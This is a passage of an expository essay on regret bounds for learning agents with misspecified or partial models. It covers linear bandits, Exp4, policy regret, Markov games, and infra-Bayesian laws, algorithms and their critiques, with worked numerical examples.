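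Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, find that a needle-in-a-haystack problem like this underlies results suggesting that learning with a misspecified representation is intractable. The number of trials needed can grow exponentially even if the linear model is accurate for every action. They point out that the example's features allow an accurate approximation but are uninformative.

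The outlook is better for an agent that accepts a larger loss. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) cites a 2020 result that, with d features and access to a simulator, a number of samples polynomial in d/ζ is enough to find a policy within order ζ√d of the best. The factor √d also appears in a lower bound for tasks with many steps. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) considers environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear up to an error of ζ. For any algorithm, some such environment makes the expected regret over T episodes of H steps at least of order

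d√(HT) + ζ√d·HT,

provided that ζ is at most 1/(4H) and T is large enough. With 100 features and ζ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.1 per step, ignoring constants.

### Approximations that fail in some places

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that bounds with a ζT term typically require a model to be accurate uniformly over the state space, whereas realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. For example, a linear model of a spring might have an error of 0.001 for small stretches and 1 for large ones. Then ζ is 1, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing, even if the agent hardly ever stretches the spring that far.

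Li and Yang's bound partly meets this objection, because their ζ measures the average error over the states and actions that a policy reaches. If a policy spends one step in a thousand on large stretches, the average error is about 0.002. The model must still be accurate on average for every relevant policy, so the bound guarantees little if one of them keeps the spring fully stretched.

The agent's own choices can also change which model fits best. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with two actions and a context x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1's average reward is 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2's is always 0.5. The agent fits a straight line to each action's rewards. If it collects data by choosing at random, the best line for action 1 crosses 0.5 exactly at x = 0.5, so picking the action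 with the higher fitted reward is right for every context. But ζ is still 0.5, because any line has an error of at least 0.5 near the jump.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated LinUCB, an upper confidence bound algorithm for linear models, on this problem. After a few hundred observations, its lines were close to the best ones and its regret was low. It then took action 1 mostly for high values of x, where the reward is always about 1. This moved its line for action 1 towards a constant 1, which would make action 1 look better everywhere. The regret per round therefore rose as LinUCB gathered more data.

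To prevent this drift, they propose an algorithm that spends a fraction ε of its rounds choosing at random. It fits its model to the remaining data, but considers only models that fit the random data nearly as well as possible. Let b be the mean squared error of the best model under random choices. If the algorithm knows b and tunes ε accordingly, its regret relative to the truly optimal policy is of order

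√(KTd) + K^(4/5) b^(2/5) T,

up to logarithmic factors, for K actions and linear models with d parameters. The bound assumes that contexts and rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It replaces the largest error with an average one, but it can still be very loose. In the example b is 1/32, and the second term is about 0.44 per round, ignoring constants. An agent that chose wrongly every time would lose 0.5. With b = 0.00001, the term would be about 0.017.

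### Wrong values and the right ranking

A false model may still rank the best action first, as in the slot machine example. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, prove regret bounds of order √T for such cases, with no term for model error. In their simplest example, two actions pay 20 and 3, and the model assumes that the first pays three times as much as the second. The model's only parameter is the second action's reward. Whatever mix of actions produced the data, the least-squares estimate of this parameter lies between 3, which fits the second action exactly, and 6.7, which fits the first. The model ranks the first action higher for every estimate in this range, so an agent that follows it always chooses the better action.

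This also works if the actions give rewards of 20 and 18, even though the best version of the model then has an error of 8.5, more than four times the difference between the rewards. But if the rewards are swapped, the model still predicts a higher reward for the first action, and an agent that follows it loses 2 in every round.

For linear models in general, Banerjee and Gopalan call a set of true rewards robust if the fitted model ranks the best action first for every mix of data. With d parameters, it is enough to check the models that fit d actions exactly, because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these. If the true rewards are robust by some margin, then LinUCB and a simpler method that explores with probability 1/√t in round t both have regret of order √T without modification. Banerjee and Gopalan also extend the idea to problems with contexts and with several steps.

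The agent can't check the condition beforehand, because it depends on the true rewards. The example with the jump at x = 0.5 fails it, since data from high values of x alone lead to the wrong ranking for low ones. These results help explain why learning with a crude model often works in practice, but they don't give an agent a guarantee in advance.

### Making the error count squared

The cost of model error can depend on ζ² instead of ζ if the agent's objective discourages large departures from some reference policy. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study agents that pay a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their own policy and the reference. Developers use similar penalties when they fine-tune language models on human feedback. The comparator is the policy with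 the highest true reward minus penalty. It plays each action with a probability proportional to the reference probability times e^(reward/λ), and this holds whether or not the true reward function is in the class. For N candidate reward functions with complexity d, the regret over T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

(d ln(NT/δ) + ζ²T)/λ.

A small step away from the maximum of a smooth function lowers its value in proportion to the square of the step's size. Suppose two actions are equally good, the reference policy plays each half the time, and λ is 1. If a model overrates one action by 0.01, that action's probability rises from 0.5 to only 0.5025, and the loss is about 0.0000125 per round.

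Much of this gain comes from the change of objective. To bound ordinary regret, we have to add the largest penalty the comparator can incur, which is λ ln K per round if the reference policy plays K actions equally often. The sum ζ²/λ + λ ln K is smallest when λ is ζ/√(ln K), where it equals 2ζ√(ln K). So when regret is measured in reward alone, the model-error term in the bound is again proportional to ζ.

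For tasks with H steps, the error term becomes ζ²H³T/λ. Both results assume that some model is accurate for every action in every context or state, and the basic algorithms require a known ζ. Hong and colleagues also warn that the penalty may not protect an agent if extreme reward errors are not rare enough (that is, if the errors are heavy-tailed).

### Competing with policies

A regret bound needs no term for model error if regret is measured only against the policies on a given list. Exp4, an algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues, has such a bound for *adversarial bandits*, where an adversary may choose new losses for all K actions in every round and the agent sees only the loss of the action it plays. Exp4 applies exponential weights to the policies. In each round it draws a policy according to the weights and plays the action it recommends.

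The update requires a loss for every policy, including those that recommended other actions. Exp4 estimates these losses. If it played an action that had probability p, it charges the loss divided by p to every policy that recommended the action, and charges nothing to the others. For example, an action with loss 0.5 and probability 0.1 gets an estimate of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. The estimates are correct on average but noisy, and the noise enters the proof through their squares. The expected square for an action is at most 1/p. Multiplying by p and adding over the K actions gives at most K. With losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret relative to a policy h with prior weight π(h) is therefore at most

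ln(1/π(h))/η + ηKT/2,

where η is the learning rate. With the best η, this is √(2TK ln(1/π(h))). For N equally weighted policies, it is √(2TK ln N). With 1,024 policies, 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1,177, compared with 186 if the agent could see every action's loss.

The prior here assigns weights to policies, not probabilities to environments. A bad prior of this kind also does much less harm. The earlier Bayes-optimal agent, which gave the good coin a weight of 2^(−20), never tried machine B and lost 250,000 over a million rounds. If Exp4 gives the policy "always play B" the same weight and "always play A" the rest, with η tuned to that weight, its expected regret is at most about 7,400. Each play of A adds to the estimated loss of "always play A", while the estimate for "always play B" stays at zero until the agent plays B. The weight of "always play B" therefore grows until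 the agent tries it.

This guarantee needs no model of the environment, but it is weak if every policy on the list is poor. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that any algorithm restricted to a class of policies or models has some linear regret when the class excludes the truth. Exp4 must also update a weight for every policy, which is impractical for a long list. Later algorithms for independent contexts instead solve a series of classification problems, but solving these exactly is generally intractable.

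If the agent sees the rewards of all N actions after each round, it can also get an adversarial guarantee by using a prior over the adversary's future rewards. Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, analyse an agent that draws all future rewards from such a prior, adds them to the past totals and plays the action with the highest sum. They split its regret into the amount expected if the prior were true and an excess caused by the mismatch between the prior and the actual adversary. For a suitable prior that treats future rewards as random noise, both parts are at most of order √(T ln N) whatever the adversary does, even if the rewards follow a pattern and the prior is therefore false.

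### When the environment reacts

Exp4's bound still holds if losses depend on the agent's earlier actions, but it evaluates the comparison policy on losses caused by the agent's actions. If the agent had followed that policy, the environment would have responded differently, so the bound doesn't limit how much better the agent would have done by following it.

Suppose the agent repeatedly plays a game with a partner in which each can cooperate or defect. The agent's loss is 0.25 if both cooperate, 0.75 if both defect, 0 if only the agent defects and 1 if only the partner does. The partner cooperates in the first round, then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates loses 0.25 per round, while one that always defects loses 0.75 in every round after the first. But in any single round, defecting lowers the agent's loss by 0.25 whatever the partner does. An agent with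 low ordinary regret therefore has to defect in nearly every round, and so loses about 0.75 per round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced *policy regret* to deal with this problem. Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the actions x_1 to x_t. If the agent plays X_1, X_2 and so on, its policy regret relative to always playing y is the expected value of

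Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret uses f_t(X_1, …, X_(t−1), y) in the second sum, so only the latest action changes. The two definitions agree if the environment is oblivious. If it isn't, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation. In the example, always cooperating has zero policy regret, and always defecting has about 0.5 per round.

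Without restrictions on the environment, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that remembers the agent's first action forever. Given two actions, the agent must start with one of them, which we can call y, with probability at least 1/2. The adversary sets the loss in every later round to 1 if the first action was y, and to 0 otherwise. The agent's expected loss is then at least half the number of later rounds, while always playing the other action would have lost nothing. Playing y first is a trap the agent can't escape, but its ordinary regret is zero because both actions have the same loss in every round after the first move.

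Low policy regret is possible if the adversary's memory is limited, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, then give it the average loss of the block as if it were a single round. The adversary may still be reacting to the previous block for the first m rounds, but after that it behaves as if the agent had always played the current action. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

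τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer blocks contain a smaller share of misleading rounds, but there are fewer of them for the algorithm to learn from. When R(J) is of order √J, the best block length τ is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

The partner in the game remembers one move, so m is 1. Arora and colleagues apply their method to Exp3, the special case of Exp4 in which each policy always plays the same action. With blocks of 47 rounds, the regret bound they quote for Exp3 gives a policy regret of at most about 42,700 over a million rounds. The agent's average loss is then at most about 0.29 per round, compared with about 0.75 for an agent with low ordinary regret.

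### Hindsight over whole episodes

Many theorists who study multi-step tasks assume that the task restarts after each episode. They compare the agent with the fixed policy that would have done best against the same sequence of opponents' policies. Opponents still react to the fixed policy's moves within an episode, so this standard avoids part of the problem with ordinary regret, but it can be impossible to meet.

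Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study games in which several players' actions together determine the rewards and the next state, and the agent can't see its opponents' actions. They show that for some game with H steps, every algorithm has hindsight regret of at least order

min(√(2^H·T), T)

over T episodes. Their game works like a combination lock with H binary digits. The agent gets the high reward only if it enters every digit correctly. After each digit it moves to one of two states, one of which means that all the digits so far were right, but the opponent changes at random from episode to episode which state that is. The agent therefore learns nothing until the end, and might as well be choosing among 2^H slot machines. With 30 steps, there are about a billion combinations. The combination never changes and the opponent ignores what happened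 in earlier episodes, so the difficulty doesn't come from a long memory.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a different reason for failure. The opponent plays H random bits in each episode, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it matches the last one. Because the bits are random, the agent has nothing to learn and can't expect more than 1/2 per episode. But if the number of episodes, T, is less than 2^(H−2), most episodes begin with a sequence of bits that appears in no other. A policy chosen in hindsight can use that sequence to recognise the episode and play the right final bit, so it earns at least 3/4 per episode on average. The agent's regret is therefore at least T/4.

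Exp4's bound, √(2TK ln N), becomes useless in both games if the agent treats each episode as one round. In the combination lock, K is the number of possible action sequences, 2^H. In the matching game, only the last action counts, so K is 2. But there are 2^(2^(H−1)) ways to choose that action based on the preceding H − 1 bits, so ln N is about 0.69 × 2^(H−1).

Appel and Kosoy add that adversarial learning, even where it is feasible, requires the environment to have a simple description within each episode. In linear adversarial bandits, for example, the reward function may change from round to round but must always be linear in the action. Because of their own lower bound, Tian and colleagues use a weaker comparator, the expected reward the agent could secure against any opponents if it knew the game. Their algorithm's regret relative to that value is of order T^(2/3), and the bound does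 not depend on how many actions the opponents have.

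## Can an agent learn from hypotheses that describe only part of its environment?

People learn that a hot stove burns without modelling the weather or the neighbours. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for every observation, so a Bayesian agent can't learn about the stove in isolation. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to restrict some observations and leave the rest open. The agent then needs a hypothesis that is correct only about the observations it restricts, which is much easier to have than a correct description of everything. But the guarantee is weaker, because it covers only what the agent could secure if everything the hypothesis leaves open turned out badly.

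### Credal sets and worst cases

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivates it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn as highly as one on black, but less than either bet on the first urn. No single probability q of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because the two bets on that urn would be worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to $100, as they do for the first urn.

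Suppose instead that the credal set for the second urn contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the agent values a bet at its lowest expected payoff over the set. Both bets on the second urn are then worth $40, while those on the first are worth $50. Under the corresponding decision rule, *maximin*, the agent chooses the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

Requiring the set to be convex does not change the lowest expected reward, because it only adds mixtures of distributions already in the set, and a mixture of two distributions gives an expected reward between theirs.

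### A predictor that picks the question

Maximin can protect an agent from an opponent too complex for it to model. Suppose two yes-or-no questions each have the answer yes with probability 1/2, independently. A predictor knows the answers, can foresee how the agent would bet on each question, and picks one to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

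A Bayesian agent has a single joint distribution over the answers and the predictor's choice. If this distribution does not depend on the agent's own betting plan, then for each question either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2. Some bet therefore always appears to be worth at least $0.05. Suppose the agent plans to bet yes on both questions. With probability 3/4 at least one true answer is no, and the predictor asks that question. The agent wins only if both answers are yes, so its expected payoff is

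1/4 × $1.1 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475.

By symmetry, every other plan that bets on both questions does equally badly.

An infra-Bayesian agent can use a credal set that contains every distribution in which the four pairs of answers are equally likely, regardless of how the choice of question depends on the answers. Every plan to bet on both questions has an expected payoff of −$0.475 under some distribution in the set. Betting on only one question also has a negative worst case, because the predictor might ask that question only when the agent would be wrong. Declining gives zero under every distribution, so the agent declines.

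The example depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the agent could flip a coin after hearing the question, and the predictor could not predict the flip, the agent would win half the time whichever question came up and gain $0.05 on average. In Kosoy's bandit model, the coin flip would not help because the adversary sees the agent's choice before responding. AXRP introduces infra-Bayesianism as a response both to such predictors and to environments too complicated to be among the agent's hypotheses.

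### What it takes for a law to be true

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *law* that gives a credal set for the next observation, for each history and action. The law is true if the environment's actual distribution always lies in that set. Within the set, the distribution can change from round to round and depend on the whole history.

A law's *maximin value* is the highest expected reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew the law and nothing else. If this value is V per round, the agent's regret under the law over T rounds is

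TV − (its lowest expected total reward in any environment that satisfies the law).

Writers on infra-Bayesianism often attribute the lowest reward to a malevolent deity called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and can do anything the law permits. Kosoy treats Murphy mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are hard to model.

Suppose machine A always pays 1/2 and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The following laws are all true:

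- Both machines can pay anything from 0 to 1.
- A always pays 1/2, and B pays 1 with probability at least 0.4.
- A can pay anything from 0 to 1, and B pays 1 with probability at least 0.6.

Their maximin values are 0, 0.5 and 0.6. An agent with low regret under all three must therefore earn an average of at least about 0.6. Appel and Kosoy note that, in general, the reward must be comparable to the highest maximin value of any true law in the class. If the class also contains the exact description of both machines, a law whose credal sets each contain one distribution, the guarantee rises to 0.7.

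Realizability is therefore a weaker condition here, but the regret bounds still apply only if some law in the class is true. Including the first law meets this condition, because it is true of any two machines with payouts between 0 and 1, but it guarantees only 0. For a useful guarantee, the class must contain a true law with a high maximin value.

Laws can also depend on past moves. In the repeated game from the previous section, the partner copied the agent's last move. Under a law that allows the partner any move, defection is the maximin choice, with a loss of 0.75 per round. Under the law that the partner copies the last move, the agent does best by cooperating and loses 0.25 per round. Another possible law is that even-numbered bits are 1 with probability 2/3 and odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. An agent that has low regret under this law and is rewarded for each even-numbered bit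 it guesses correctly must get about two-thirds of them right. This guarantee concerns reward, so it does not settle whether Solomonoff's predictor converges to the probability 2/3.

The agent can have a prior over laws and minimise its average regret under them. It assumes the worst only about what each law leaves open, and weighs the laws against each other in the ordinary Bayesian way.

### Updating without abandoning a plan

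Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in a credal set can make a maximin agent reverse its own plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportion. Bet X pays $1 if the drawn ball is black or yellow, and bet Y pays $1 if it is red or yellow. X wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, while Y might win with probability only 1/3, so the agent plans to take X. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. Y still wins with probability at least 1/3, but X might now have no chance of winning, so the agent switches to Y. Both bets pay the same on yellow, so ruling out yellow seems a poor reason to switch.

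Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the agent keeps the expected reward from outcomes that did not occur and adds it to each distribution's evaluation as a fixed offset. If there are n black balls, the offset for both bets is (60 − n)/90. Adding n/90 for black gives X a value of 2/3, while adding 30/90 for red gives Y a value of (90 − n)/90, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore still prefers X. If the credal set contains a single distribution, the offset does not affect the choice, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

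### Learning which laws hold

An *infra-bandit* is a law in which the credal set depends only on the current action. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that every countable class of infra-bandits with finitely many actions is learnable. The agent plays the action with the best average so far and occasionally tries the others. It does this less and less often but never stops exploring.

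An adversary can mislead this agent for a while but can't keep its long-run average below the best average the true law guarantees. Suppose the law guarantees an average of at least 0.4 from machine A and 0.3 from machine B. The adversary makes B pay 0.9 for its first 1,000 plays and 0.3 from then on, while A always pays 0.4. B's average stays above 0.4 until its 6,000th play, when the agent switches to A. By then B has averaged 0.4 per play, the same as A would have paid, so the agent has no regret relative to the law's maximin value.

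The post also reports Kosoy's more general theorem that a class of laws with finitely many hidden states is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the adversary does within the law. As with ordinary environments, Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable countable class of laws if the prior gives every law in it positive weight. Traps are still a problem, because the heaven and hell environments are themselves laws.

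### Too many actions to try one by one

Adversarial bandit algorithms already give good bounds when the set of actions is finite. Kosoy's thesis deals with infinitely many actions, where the agent needs some structure to learn about one action from another. In one example, a controller sets the traffic lights in a small city each day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach and another from there to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The controller observes the number of trips on each road and wants to minimise waiting at red lights.

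The average number of trips on the third road and the average total for the beach and the cinema are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema can depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. Methods for fixed distributions don't apply, because the split can change unpredictably. Adversarial methods for infinitely many actions require the reward to depend on the action in a regular way, but drivers might suddenly change route when a red light exceeds a certain length. A law can fix the two averages and leave the split open. In the worst case, everyone takes the road with the longer wait, so the best setting treats the two intersections alike. The controller has to learn the two averages but doesn't need to predict where people will go.

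Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is a version of the upper confidence bound method:

1. Keep a set of laws that are plausible given the data, and select the one with the highest maximin value.
2. Play the best action for that law repeatedly, until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially.
3. Discard the laws that fit this average badly, then select again.

While the averages are consistent with the selected law, the agent's average reward is at least about that law's maximin value. This value is at least as high as the true law's because the algorithm selects optimistically. If the averages are inconsistent with the selected law, the agent has evidence against it. The algorithm uses averages because the distribution can change every round, but the average must still approximately satisfy the true law.

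For finitely many possible outcomes, the regret over N rounds is at most of order

(RZ²/s)√(WN),

up to logarithmic factors. Here Z is the dimension of the space of laws, W is the number of independent equations in each law, and R depends on how the parameters describe the laws. The factor s is small if an average outcome can nearly satisfy the law but still be far from every distribution that the law allows. The number of actions does not appear in the bound. If there is also a clear gap between the laws that call for different actions, regret grows only logarithmically with N.

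These results require a law to consist of linear equations for the average outcome. For example, a law can specify that beach and cinema trips average 0.6 in total, but not that they average at least 0.6. Kosoy found that even simple classes of inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The agent also usually has to observe more than its reward, because an equation about the average reward alone either fixes it exactly or doesn't constrain it. If the agent sees only its reward, one remedy is to include equations for the average of the reward's square and higher powers in the law.

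### Choosing actions that tell laws apart

Appel and Kosoy give a general theory of which classes of laws an agent can learn, based on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses in 2021. The coefficient measures how much reward an agent must give up to find out whether its current estimate is wrong.

Let E be the agent's current estimate of the environment and let p be the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For an ordinary hypothesis M, let V(M) be the expected reward of its best action and r(M, p) the expected reward of choosing according to p. The coefficient is

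min over p of the max over M of V(M) − r(M, p),

where M ranges over the hypotheses whose expected squared Hellinger distance from E, for actions chosen according to p, is at most ε². (Hellinger distance is a measure of the difference between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1.) The agent must do well under every hypothesis that its own actions would fail to distinguish from the estimate.

Suppose machine A always pays 1/2, and the agent estimates that machine B pays 1 with probability 1/4. The only alternative is that B pays 1 with probability 3/4. The squared Hellinger distance between the two possibilities is 0.134 for each play of B and zero for each play of A. If ε² is 0.001, playing B slightly more than 0.75% of the time is enough to distinguish them. The agent then loses about 0.0019 per round if its estimate is right, so the coefficient is about 0.0019. An agent that never played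 B would lose 0.25 per round if the alternative were true.

Appel and Kosoy make three changes to extend this to laws:

- **Distance has a direction.** If the estimate is that B pays half the time, the law "B pays at least 40% of the time" is at distance zero from it, because data that fit the estimate can never refute the law. The reverse distance is not zero, since the law allows other payouts.
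- **The estimate determines the expected reward.** A law gives only a lower limit on the reward, so regret compares the law's maximin value with the reward that the estimate predicts.
- **The cutoff is gradual.** A law at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with only half its regret. Appel and Kosoy needed this change because a sharp cutoff gave no guarantee for laws just beyond it.

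The resulting algorithm estimates the environment, chooses its actions to minimise the modified coefficient, and repeats. Its regret over T rounds is at most

2T × (the coefficient) + α + 2Tδ.

Here ε² is β/T, where β bounds the estimate's total error relative to the true law and α bounds how much the estimate overstates the agent's reward. Each bound may fail with probability δ. For ordinary hypotheses, a small error implies little overstatement, but for laws it does not. Suppose the true law is that a machine pays at least 0.7, and the machine always pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the law, so its error relative to the law is zero, but the agent would overestimate its reward by 0.1 every round.

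The estimator therefore has to control both quantities. Appel and Kosoy model it on a prediction market. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, uses the same approach. Each law has one bettor, which profits when the market's forecast departs from what the law allows. A pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant for every outcome. If the estimate kept making large errors relative to a true law, that law's bettor would eventually have more money than the whole market contains, which is impossible.

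This resembles the proof of the mixture inequality, which uses the fact that no hypothesis's posterior weight can exceed 1, and it gives a similar bound. For N laws, β is at most ln(2N/δ), which is about 12.2 when N = 1,024 and δ = 0.01. The bound on α is of order √T.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, then regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds do not match. For example, when the coefficient scales as √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4), ignoring estimation error, while the lower bound is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

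For Kosoy's linear laws, the theory reduces the factor Z² in the regret bound to Z. It also improves the bound for tasks with many steps. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each state and action has a credal set for the reward and the next state. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of

Õ(H√(S³AT)),

where the tilde means that the expression omits logarithmic factors. The earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues' work on Markov games, was

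Õ(H²(SAT²)^(1/3)).

Both measure regret against the maximin value, which avoids the exponential lower bound for hindsight regret. The new bound grows as √T instead of T^(2/3). It also depends differently on H, but part of that difference comes from an extra assumption. Appel and Kosoy require that, in at least one environment the law allows, the expected remaining reward never exceeds 1, which accounts for one factor of H. If that factor is removed from the earlier bound, the new one is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 20 million episodes. After 20 billion episodes, the new bound is about a third of the earlier one.

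Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in this setting. Such an algorithm exists for a related problem, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's actions. Here the agent would have to observe how the environment selects from the credal set, which they consider unnatural.

### A rule for every fourth and ninth bit

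A true law can rule out some of the contrived failures that ordinary regret bounds permit, such as the policy that takes a wasteful action as long as the observations follow the square-free numbers.

Suppose the observation is bad at every square-free position and good elsewhere. A bad observation adds 1 to the agent's loss, and the wasteful action adds 0.1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers the law that every fourth and every ninth observation is good, with no restriction on the others. The sequence obeys this law because no multiple of 4 or 9 is square-free. A counter that restarts every 36 rounds is enough to track the law.

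Two-thirds of positions are multiples of neither 4 nor 9. Under this law, the worst case for an agent that always avoids the wasteful action is that all of these positions are bad, which gives an average loss of 0.667. About 60.8% of positions are square-free, so an agent with the contrived policy loses 0.608 + 0.1 = 0.708 per round on the square-free sequence. This sequence is consistent with the law, so the policy's regret under the law is at least 0.041 per round. An agent that learns the law therefore cannot fail in this way.

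This works only if the law is a close enough approximation. If the wasteful action added only 0.05, the total would be 0.658, which is below 0.667, so the law would no longer rule out the failure. Adding the rule that every 25th observation is good lowers the law's worst-case loss to 0.64, which rules out the failure again.

A narrow class of laws does not give this protection. If the class contains only infra-bandits, the agent can still take the wasteful action whenever good and bad observations strictly alternate. This is because an infra-bandit either makes a long alternating sequence very unlikely or allows every observation to be bad, in which case the agent would lose more than it does from the waste.

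### When things go better than any law predicts

Matolcsi, who wrote the post, concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are still weak. The main problem is that an agent with unexplained good luck can act badly and still meet its regret bound. Suppose the only true law in the class puts no constraint on the observations. In the worst case every observation is bad, and the loss is 1 per round. If only half the observations are actually bad, an agent that always takes the wasteful action loses 0.6 per round. This is well below 1, so the regret bound allows it. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that the stove burns. It finds a coin in its pocket on a sunny day, can't explain its luck, and may touch the stove again.

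Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove because it is exploring, as early chemists did when they tried things that must have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the example has already burned its hand many times, and that good weather should not remove a guarantee about stoves. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound alone does not stop the agent from touching the stove again, but argued that a natural algorithm, such as one based on upper confidence bounds, would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

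Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour. One candidate required the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when the law includes a little random noise. Under complete ignorance, the policy "avoid the wasteful action unless an observation is good" is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent, because in the worst case no observation is ever good. With noise, good observations sometimes occur, and the policy's mistake lowers the agent's reward. Kosoy withdrew the proposal because a law and a more detailed version of it can both be true while no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to keep touching the stove occasionally, since some hypothesis will always allow for a hidden benefit.

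Another possible remedy is to add laws that limit how bad everything else can be, such as "the stove burns, and the average loss from other causes is at most 0.5". Matolcsi objects that the average must be taken over some period. Any fixed period fails if good and bad observations come in blocks that double in length. An average over the agent's whole life depends on how patient the agent is, and allowing laws to depend on that can make the class unlearnable. For example, under one such law the stove burns the agent for half its effective lifetime and then turns things to gold, and the agent would have to spend half its life being burned to test this.

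Matolcsi also doubts that a class of laws could be small enough to fit in an agent and still explain most of the good things that happen. Kosoy finds it natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists, though the two points she offers in support don't identify a suitable class. She notes that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computation is intractable only under hardness assumptions like P ≠ NP, and that deep learning already shows that simple algorithms can succeed across many domains.

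### False promises and copies of suffering

False promises in Morse code can still deceive the agent if its prior favours laws that require the environment to make such promises and keep them. If the environment were free to do anything, the worst case would be bad observations. The agent therefore concludes that a law must require the promise, and it complies. Matolcsi thinks a prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, as it might for ordinary Bayesian agents.

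Another objection is that *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which extends the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, implies the *monotonicity principle*, under which an agent acts as if no event had negative value. Matolcsi argues that the same problem arises outside physicalism if the laws place no constraints on unobserved parts of the universe and the badness of identical experiences grows more slowly than their number.

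Suppose the badness of n identical experiences of suffering is √n. If the worst case already contains a billion copies, one more adds only about 0.000016. A good experience has no copies in the worst case, so creating the first one counts in full. The agent would therefore create a suffering person to produce a small pleasure elsewhere, such as a child getting an ice cream.

Kosoy agrees that the principle is a serious problem but says it follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes this assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its description of the world. She conjectures that these properties are important for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary. She also mentions other ways to explain or avoid the principle. She stresses that she is proposing research directions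 and does not want anyone to build a powerful AI on these assumptions now.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores a finite set of distributions with their offsets, applies the infra-Bayesian update, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. To check the program, they gave it a single distribution and found that its results were identical to those of an ordinary Bayesian agent on four problems, each with two slot machines.

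In their next experiment, the first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst this loses 0.3 per round compared with playing the first machine, while always playing the first could lose 0.5 compared with playing the second. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that each machine's probability was at a particular end of its range, so some chose the first machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also make a Bayesian agent choose the second. The experiment shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on a prior the problem doesn't supply, but it doesn't show that every reasonable prior does worse than the infra-Bayesian approach.

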